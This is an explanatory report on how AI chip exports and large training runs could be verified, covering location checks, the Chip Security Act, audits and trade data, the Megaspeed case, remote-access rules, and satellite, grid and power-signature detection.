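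The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips each should detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than reply timing. CSET also expects reply timing to work better as the number of chips grows. This makes sense because a server can repeat a check at almost no cost, while every inspection needs people on site.

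Running so many scenarios protects the result against a wrong guess about any single input, but a mistake in the model's structure would affect all of them. The measure also doesn't show how many diverted chips either method would find. A cheap method can produce more detections per dollar and still miss most of the smuggling. Inspections would still be useful because a failed timing check can't show where the chip has gone, and CSET would keep them for investigating leads.

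According to the study, location checks should generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but they have significant shortcomings that limit their net value and have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost might deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know how much. The study supports reply timing as the best available location check but gives no detection probability that a verifier could put into the formulas for combined layers.

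The location checks CSET recommends would resemble a registry, because one organisation would know the intended location of every chip and remain responsible for checking it, even if the chip changed hands several times. The chip designers, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Department of Commerce agency that enforces export controls, could take this role. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends letting companies choose their own methods during a trial period, after which BIS could require the best ones.

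### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require checks of this kind on AI chips that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries. Members of both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. That version, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. A July redraft, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the advocacy group American Compass. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill.

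The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, shows how much discretion the bill had come to leave to the Secretary of Commerce. It would require a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The mechanism could be any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
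- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- reply timing through a trusted landmark server
- another method, or a combination, that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. American companies that rely on statements would have to certify that they keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal.

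| Step in the June text | Deadline after enactment | If enacted at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirements | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms, if the Secretary wants one | 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

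The June text also contains the beginnings of a registry. The Secretary may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and may require anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes the chips to supply the information. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory rather than left to the Secretary's discretion, because it would help enforcement now and could later help verify a treaty. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them.

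Some requirements became weaker between versions. The committee's March text, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism couldn't confirm that a chip was still in an approved place. In the June text, the rule "may" include that duty but doesn't have to. If the rule omits it, BIS may never learn that a chip has stopped responding, which is the most common sign that a smuggler has disconnected it. The Secretary could also waive the Act's requirements after concluding that they were an undue burden on American competitiveness and inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers hadn't dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips.

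Chip companies have opposed the Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

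Foster's account fits the technical evidence. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says Nvidia would need only a firmware update (new low-level software for the chip). IAPS estimates that the work could take as little as six months. The objection that new chip designs take two or three years therefore hardly applies to reply timing, and the June text could not force companies to change their hardware to verify a chip's location. It is less certain that the checks would withstand a skilled attacker, but AI Frontiers argues that even an insecure check would add a useful layer by giving BIS an early signal of suspicious activity.

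In July 2025 several industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, also warned the House committee that the measures could "come at too great a cost" without achieving their stated goals. They asked for a review of technical feasibility before any legislation. The later versions partly met this request by adding the report to Congress and more consultation. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) went further, arguing that tracking was not yet viable and risked doing more harm than good.

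The harder objection to answer is that foreign buyers may distrust and avoid chips that report to servers under American supervision, which could benefit Huawei. Nvidia has said that its chips should contain no backdoors or kill switches, and Chinese authorities have questioned their security. In reply, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that campaigns for the bill, states that the Act explicitly forbids such features. That overstates the June wording, under which nothing in the section may be construed to direct the Secretary to require them. A nervous customer might want a plain prohibition. Reply timing doesn't need a kill switch or access to the data on a chip, so the objection is mainly about what buyers fear. American companies could still lose sales because of those fears, and if buyers switched to Chinese chips, an American registry wouldn't cover that computing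 capacity.

In July 2026, after a move to add the Act and two other export measures to the defence bill, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. The Act was therefore close to becoming law but not yet in force, and its final wording could differ from the June text.

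### What a registry cannot show

Even a perfect registry and location check would not show what a chip is computing. A chip in Malaysia signs its reply to the location check the same way whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The registry also would not reveal a user who rents the chip from another country, because the recorded owner and address would still be correct. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the negotiated defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Enforcing those licences would depend on cloud companies checking who their customers are.

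American export enforcement also does not cover chips inside the United States. The June text could not direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to them. That is reasonable for a law against smuggling, but a registry built on the Act could not support a limit on AI training in the United States.

Registry entries need outside evidence. Reply timing can confirm that a particular chip is near its registered address, but not that the registered owner controls it. A verifier would have to check ownership against bank payments and company accounts, and someone would have to see the remains of any chip reported as scrapped. An operator's periodic signed statement that all its chips are accounted for is not independent evidence if the operator also fills in the registry.

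## Financial audits and supply-chain intelligence

A company that leaves chips out of a registry has still paid for them, and someone has still shipped them. Suppliers, banks, insurers and customs offices keep their own records of those payments and shipments. Auditors and supply-chain analysts can compare these records with the registry.

### Comparing the books with the registry

An auditor could check a registry against at least six kinds of record, and each can disagree with it for innocent reasons.

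| Record | What the auditor compares with the registry | An innocent reason for a mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server purchases | Number of servers and their serial numbers | Some servers are still on the way |
| Leases | Chips the operator uses but doesn't own | The owner registered them |
| Depreciation | Purchase cost implied by the yearly write-down | The company assumes a longer working life |
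| Cloud revenue | Chip-hours billed to customers | The operator resells capacity that it rents |
| Insurance | Value of the equipment at each address | The policy also covers other machinery |
| Power bills | Average electricity demand | The chips are often idle |

Accountants spread the cost of a server over its expected life, so an auditor can work out the purchase price from the yearly depreciation alone. Customers' invoices show the minimum number of chips an operator must have used. Eight thousand chips can supply at most 70 million chip-hours a year, so an operator that billed for 84 million must have used other chips as well. Insurance records are useful because an owner who understates the equipment at an address may be unable to claim for it after a fire.

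Suppose a cloud company's books show $360 million of servers with eight chips each, but the registry lists only 8,000 of its chips. At $300,000 per server, the company bought 1,200 servers, or 9,600 chips. If the 1,600 unregistered chips are as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in six months.

This gap depends heavily on the assumed price. If the company paid $360,000 per server because the price included networking equipment and support, the same money bought exactly 8,000 chips. The auditor should therefore match the serial numbers on the invoices to those in the registry instead of dividing the total by a typical price.

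The power bill is another check. Suppose each running chip needs about 1.6 kW, including its share of the server, the cooling and the rest of the building. The site should then draw about 12.8 MW if the registry is right, and about 15.4 MW if all 9,600 chips are running there. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference would add about $1.8 million to the yearly bill.

A load near 15.4 MW would suggest that unregistered chips are running at the site. A load near 12.8 MW would be harder to interpret. The extra chips might be in another building or another country, or they might not exist. They might also be running on site, because 9,600 chips would draw 12.8 MW if they averaged 1.33 kW each.

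Even if the serial numbers confirm that the company bought 9,600 chips, it may have an honest explanation for why its purchases differ from the registry. Some servers may have arrived after the registry's last update, or may be spares in a warehouse. The company may have returned faulty ones, sold some, or moved some to a subsidiary that registered them under its own name. Most of these events should have left a document with someone outside the company, such as a delivery note, a warranty claim or a payment from a buyer. If the company can't produce one, the auditor has good grounds to ask for an inspection.

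Ordinary company audits would probably miss a gap of this size. Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and the 1,600 chips, at $37,500 each, cost $60 million. For a company that buys $50 billion of equipment a year, that is about 0.1% of equipment spending. The same purchase would stand out in the accounts of a small trading company, so audits work best on the kind of firm that smugglers tend to use as a front, though such firms may not be audited.

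A specialised chip auditor could look for smaller gaps. Avellar (2026) writes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS has no system for accrediting independent auditors, and thinks one could help the agency, which has a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The auditors would still need records from outside the company, because the company could falsify its own books to match the registry.

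### Bank reports and true owners

Banks see payments that a company may leave out of its books. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal to use bank data to monitor AI hardware. Governments could require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware, watch payments to known chip makers and compare both with customs records. The proposal is modelled on the suspicious activity reports that American banks file when they suspect money laundering or other crimes. Wasil and colleagues cite one such report from the early 2010s that led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in criminal proceeds.

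A bank usually knows who paid whom and how much, but not what was shipped. At the price in the invented example, $30 million would buy about 800 chips. A large cloud company might make such a payment every week, but the same payment from a trading company that opened last year and has no data centre deserves a closer look. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that an evader could make its purchases less visible by using shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. A bank that knows only about the shell company has little reason to find the payment odd.

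Ownership checks are meant to reveal who is behind such companies, and they already matter for export licences. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, wherever the subsidiaries operate (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A seller in Taiwan therefore can't rely on a buyer's address in Singapore. It has to find the buyer's ultimate parent company, and often the beneficial owners, the people who own or control that parent.

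Avellar recommends that exporters use specialised software to search corporate filings for links to restricted companies. Exporters could also compare a buyer's declared use of the chips with public evidence of its business. An order for 500 servers from a furniture importer, for example, would need an explanation. These checks can stop a sale before the chips leave, but Avellar warns that ownership screening can't monitor a buyer afterwards. Ownership screening also depends on honest filings, and a person who lends their name to a hidden owner can make a filing look ordinary.

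| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Bank reports of suspicious payments | In use against financial crime in general |
| Duty on banks to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware | Proposed by Wasil and colleagues |
| Checks on a chip buyer's parent company | In use, because licences depend on where the parent has its headquarters |
| Customer checks and remote-access safeguards for some chip sales to China | Licence condition since January 2026 |
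| Independent auditors accredited by BIS | Proposed |
| Cloud companies' reports of large training jobs to a central body | Proposed, and only partly in place |

The January condition applies to chips such as Nvidia's H200. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), BIS will consider licences to export them to China case by case if the exporter meets strict requirements, including these checks.

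### Comparing two countries' trade statistics

Analysts can also look for diversion without access to company records. A server that goes from Malaysia to China should appear in official statistics twice, as a Malaysian export and as a Chinese import. Analysts compare the two countries' totals for the same type of goods over the same period. If China recorded many more imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded exports to China, some exporters may have hidden shipments from customs or misdescribed them.

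Suppose, again with invented figures, that China recorded $3 billion of server imports from Malaysia over two years, while Malaysia recorded only $1 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $2 billion were all AI servers at $300,000 each, those servers would contain about 53,000 chips.

A gap in this direction would be consistent with smuggling. A smuggler has a reason to deceive customs officers in the country of departure, but less reason to hide the goods on arrival. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling US-restricted chips is not illegal within China.

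Differences in how the two countries count trade could also explain some of the gap. An importing country usually records the goods' country of origin, while an exporting country records their expected destination. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it on to China, China may count an import from Malaysia while Malaysia counts an export to Singapore. An analyst could test this by checking whether Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to account for the gap.

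Other explanations probably can't account for most of a gap this large. Import values normally include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but adding 10% for these would raise the invented Malaysian figure to only $1.1 billion. Some servers leave in one year and arrive in the next, though this matters less over two years than over one. The two countries may also put the same machine under different product codes, or treat goods that pass through free-trade zones differently, and the totals alone can't show how much trade these differences affect.

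The product codes in trade data are too broad to identify AI chips. The technology site Tom's Hardware noted that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia began accelerating right after new American restrictions on chip sales to China, but that the codes don't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Malaysia was also building its own data centres, so a rise in imports could be entirely lawful.

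Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a country's imports with the needs of its declared data centres. If the declared sites had room for 20,000 chips and the country imported servers containing 50,000, the verifier would know to look for roughly 30,000 more. This comparison works only for chips that cross a border, so a country that makes its own chips or has a large stock of old ones could avoid the check.

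### The C4ADS study

Unlike national totals, records of individual shipments and contracts can show which products and companies were involved. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), published in September 2026 by C4ADS, a research organisation in Washington, draws on such records. It combines Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and corporate data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China.

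According to the government records, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without credentials. Most buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

In the trade data, Kondi found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, a little less than the value of one eight-chip server in the invented example.

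The corporate data concerned Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American investigators are examining. Kondi describes a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Bloomberg and the New York Times had reported that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025.

These quantities are small. Even if all 56 chips were as fast as H100s and worked together, they would need about a year and a half to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. If each chip cost $30,000, the 50 shipments contained roughly 450 more chips.

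Kondi argues that the true volume is almost certainly higher. The government records cover only about six months, and the study counts a chip only if a document names it. It would miss chips bought under a contract for "computing equipment" or shipped under a false description. The study is therefore most likely to miss purchases by the people who most want to hide them.

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined an estimate based on alleged diversions outside China with one based on the resale market inside China. The roughly 500 chips that C4ADS found are less than 0.1% of the central figure. Epoch AI's estimate depends on guesses about how much smuggling goes unnoticed, but even its lower end is hundreds of times the C4ADS count.

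This kind of count is a minimum only if the documents are accurate. A university may cancel an order after signing the contract, or a dealer may supply a cheaper chip than the one on the invoice. Still, public records would have to be badly wrong for the true total to be near zero. The records are most useful for finding routes and companies to investigate, and are of little use for estimating how many chips pass through them.

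### Megaspeed's imports and its data centres

The Megaspeed case is a real example of the comparison between purchases and registered chips. Bloomberg, as quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

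The difference doesn't prove diversion, because some chips may have been in storage, at sites Nvidia didn't visit, or delivered after the count. A total compiled from import records can also count a server twice if it enters two countries. Epoch AI includes the 50,000 chips in its table of alleged diversions, but its model's range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which the company said there was "no evidence" that it had broken export rules. The company also said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months. Nvidia has said the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year".

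The inspections could show that Megaspeed's declarations were correct, but checking whether they were complete requires the import total. To show that they were complete, Megaspeed would have to say where the other 50,000 chips are or show that the total is wrong.

In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census by a firm that Megaspeed pays is weaker evidence than one by a government. Megaspeed's census would be much stronger evidence if it listed serial numbers, which Nvidia and the server makers could compare with their sales records.

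The case also shows that a company's account of its own leadership can mislead. Singapore's government said that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had also been its chairwoman and one of its key controllers. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, but found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed said that Huang left in August 2025 and that its business is "legitimate and lawful".

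Regulators can act before they settle such questions. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and on 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule that added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a blacklist of buyers who need a licence for American goods. BIS will normally refuse these companies licences. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't state that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). An agency can use ambiguous financial and trade evidence to cut off further supply, even if the evidence wouldn't support a conviction. But it may blacklist an innocent company, and blacklisting doesn't recover any chips that have already gone.

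### Who is renting the chips

A company can train a model on chips it couldn't have bought, even if the chips stay where their owner registered them. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. They planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports (Fortune, 2025).

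Much of this renting was lawful. BIS had concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In early 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't import the chips. The institute expected any restriction to require stricter customer checks.

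Cloud companies already know their customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses. Finding out who owns a customer is harder, as it is with chip sales. Unlike a chip seller, a cloud company keeps dealing with the customer after the sale, so it can see how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can cut the customer off.

A customer might also divide a large training run among several accounts. In banking, splitting a large payment to avoid a reporting requirement is called structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) studies the equivalent in computing. The customer could train a model in stages, with each job continuing from the previous job's partly trained model, or run the parts at the same time and exchange updates between them. It could also disguise training as other work, such as a weather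 simulation.

Seferis and Fist conclude that a verifier could probably detect all three. Cloud companies would record each job's chips, running time, network traffic and energy use, most of which they already track, and link them to a verified customer. They would then report large jobs to a central body, using customer codes instead of names to protect privacy, and that body could look for jobs that belong together. For example, training in stages means moving the unfinished model from one account to the next, and for a model with 500 billion parameters, that means transferring a terabyte even at two bytes per parameter.

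The central body would need reports of jobs well below the legal limit. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP and companies reported only jobs above 10^25, a developer could exceed the limit with eleven jobs of 10^25 FLOP each without reporting any of them. A lower reporting threshold would catch those jobs, but the body would also have to sort through many more ordinary ones.

The scheme aims only to slow a developer down. Seferis and Fist assume that the developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months, and they would count it as a success to stretch that to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. They also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can handle frontier training. They say the exact number isn't important, but it may matter more than they suggest, because a run of 10^26 FLOP over 18 months needs only about 5,300 H100s, which many smaller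 cloud companies could supply. Each company would have to keep honest records and share them, possibly across borders. Seferis and Fist see this cooperation between countries as the main obstacle.

### The November 2026 rule

In November 2026 the United States extended its export controls to some rented computing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

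Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for other customers may need a licence before it starts providing computing power on this scale to a Chinese company.

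"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. That is low compared with what frontier training needs. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take just over a year to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP.

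The rule adds up capacity across data centres that share resources as one system, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between their own connected buildings. Operators that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal "contestable". BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January.

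BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent can be exempt, but the exporter must report those sales. The licence applications and sales reports should give BIS a record of buyers in several of the countries where analysts have had to rely on trade data.

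Companies do much of the checking. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on indirect owners. The licence requirement depends on what a company knows, and knowledge in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. A company is therefore at legal risk if it ignores obvious warning signs, but may not be if a customer has deceived it convincingly.

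A customer could still pass these checks by hiding its parent company, or by renting modest amounts from several unconnected operators, none of which would see the total. Comparing records across operators would make both easier to detect, and the central body that Seferis and Fist propose could do this. The rule also does little to enforce a limit on training, because it restricts who may use the chips rather than what they use them for. An American company that rented 30,000 chips in Malaysia for a forbidden training run would not need a licence under the new remote-access provision.

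## Satellite images, electricity records and chip telemetry

Registries, audits and customs data depend on documents, which an evader can forge. Physical evidence is harder to fake. A working AI chip draws electricity and turns almost all of it into heat, and a verifier can look for signs of both from outside a building. At a declared site, the verifier can also measure power use and chip activity to find out what kind of work the chips are doing.

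### Finding data centres from above

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the main hall of a large data centre is a big building with a flat, often pale roof, and looks much like a warehouse in satellite images. Analysts tell the two apart by what surrounds the building. A substation, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment suggest a data centre, while a building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

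Cooling towers, which release heat into the air, have circular fans several feet across that are visible in satellite images with 50-centimetre pixels. Air-cooled chillers have smaller fans that are generally visible only with pixels smaller than 30 centimetres, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. Commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing all of Malaysia once would cost at least $5 million.

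Cooling equipment distinguishes a data centre from other buildings of its size because a data centre produces far more heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat but fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. The kind of cooling tower it needs is economical only above 5 to 10 MW and normally serves much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual, but smaller data centres use more ordinary cooling equipment.

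| H100-equivalents at the site | Heat to remove | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The main test on real sites comes from a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). They conclude that satellites can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that detection weakens sharply below that.

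They also acknowledge that this limit rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They don't say how many large sites were in the sample, which matters because even a perfect score on 30 sites would be consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. They don't give a false-alarm rate either. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 5,900 false leads.

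A site at this limit could still complete a 10^26 FLOP run within a year, which would break two of the four limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think a verifier can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. They say this question is under-investigated.

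Satellite images can't show the chips inside a building. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the images reveal little about the number and type of chips at a site or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the hardware is invisible but argues that images can still support broad estimates of capacity and independent checks on construction. Its case studies of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis found that company announcements did not always match what was visible on the ground. Satellites can photograph a country without its permission, whereas aircraft and drones take sharper pictures but need access to its airspace.

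### Finding steady loads on the grid

Parshall investigates whether electricity data could reveal much smaller sites. The smallest in the study has 16 H100s, the most that could stay unregistered under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Small sites matter because a developer can divide a training run among many groups of chips. Each group trains its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanges updates with the others.

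A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW and typically draws about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kW per chip. Sixteen chips therefore draw about 16 kW around the clock, or about 26 kW with cooling. That is as much as 20 American homes use. A site of this size would stand out on a household meter, so Parshall concentrates on the roughly 21 million commercial and industrial meters in the United States.

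Two measurements separate a training site from most businesses. The first is its average load. Only about 943,000 American commercial buildings, or 16%, average more than 25 kW. The second is the load factor:

load factor = average load / peak load

A shop that averages 30 kW and peaks at 60 kW has a load factor (average power divided by peak power) of 0.5, which is typical of businesses that close at night. A training site's load factor is close to 1. Of 796 real buildings that average at least 50 kW, Parshall found only six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to all 943,000 buildings, about 7,000 ordinary ones would look like training sites, and a verifier could check that many. About 85% of American commercial meters are already smart meters, which can record use often enough for this test.

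Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful, and think a steady load of 100 kW, about four times that of Parshall's smallest site, would not stand out from the loads of customers with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or round-the-clock operations. Parshall's sample consists mostly of university and public buildings, so it can't show whether they are right. Cold stores and telephone exchanges are the most likely to cause false alarms, so a sample with more of them would probably have a higher false-alarm rate.

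Utilities already search their records for hidden loads. According to court filings cited by Parshall, Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 2,800 kWh a month, an average load of only 3.8 kW. In Washington State, the Chelan County utility had identified 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines by March 2018.

The closest precedent is in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year by 2011. Parshall estimates from police records that there were 3,000 to 4,800 of these sites and that the lights at each drew 20 to 32 kW, about as much as 16 chips with their cooling. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, installed smart meters, analysed their data and later added energy balancing, which compares the electricity entering part of the grid with the total on customers' meters. If normal losses in the wires don't explain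 the difference, someone may be stealing power. The utility used about 9,100 measuring points, mostly on equipment it already had, and reported that theft fell by more than 80%.

Energy balancing helped, but it didn't cause most of that fall. BC Hydro attributes the reduction to its whole smart-meter programme. Theft had been declining since 2012, and the utility began balancing across feeders, the lines that leave local substations, only in its 2016 financial year. The 80% is also a drop in the amount of electricity stolen, which doesn't show how many sites the utility found, since some growers may have stopped stealing because they expected to be caught.

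Balancing also detects only unmetered electricity. If a hidden training site pays its bills, its consumption appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The verifier would then have to recognise the site from its load pattern. A regulator would have to ask the utility to look for such a site because, as Parshall notes, a utility has little reason to look for a customer who pays the proper commercial rate.

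A site behind a larger customer's meter is even harder to find, because the meter records only the total. At a factory that averages 500 kW, a 16-chip site would add about 5%, which a new machine or a hot summer could also explain. Parshall assumes that electricity data would miss any site that uses less than a fifth of the host's load. On that assumption, about 235,000 American host sites could hide 16 chips, but fewer than a thousand could hide 2,048, which need 3.3 MW. Electricity records can identify possible hosts, but inspectors would have to visit a sample of them to find the chips.

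If the hidden site makes up a larger share of the load, even a crude check often works. Parshall tested one that flags any meter whose monthly consumption rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. The test added a hidden site's load to the records of 804 real meters. When the customer's own load was one to five times the site's, the check missed 17% to 26% of sites, depending on their size. It also flagged 17 of the meters when no hidden site had been added, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, the 943,000 buildings above 25 kW would produce about 20,000 false alarms. The check would also miss a site that was already running when the records began, because consumption would not rise.

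Detection becomes harder further from the site. In another test, Parshall added the power draw of real training jobs to recordings from the California Institute of Technology's electricity network. At the supply to a single building, the detector flagged a 16-chip site switching on in at least 98% of trials, with no more than 2.5 false alarms a week. At a supply about 20 times as large, it could no longer detect the site from the total load. Even a few false alarms per feeder would overwhelm a national system. One a day on each of the roughly 200,000 American feeders would give the verifier six million a month.

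All these results assume that the electricity data hasn't been falsified, which a treaty body can't count on if the evader is a government. They also leave out sites that generate their own power.

### Recognising training in a building's power draw

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied whether a meter on a declared site's power supply could show that the site's chips were training AI models.

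Chips that train one model together calculate at high power at the same time, then exchange results at lower power. They repeat this cycle about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls regularly. Inference (answering users' queries) also makes power fluctuate, but usually without a regular pattern because requests start and finish at different times.

The beat can drift, for example when one overheated chip slows all the others. A test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated training runs when the beat was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. It splits a recording into short overlapping intervals and measures the strength of each frequency in each interval. It then finds the sequence of frequencies, one per interval, that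 best combines a strong signal with small changes in frequency. The tracker detected at least 96% of runs at every level of drift they tried, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A utility's ordinary 15-minute records are therefore too infrequent to use, but a verifier would need only modest equipment.

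These results all come from simulated data. In each five-minute recording, either training or inference used 90% of the power available for AI work, and smaller training jobs used the rest. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from earlier research based on published measurements. They built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real recordings, so the false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate.

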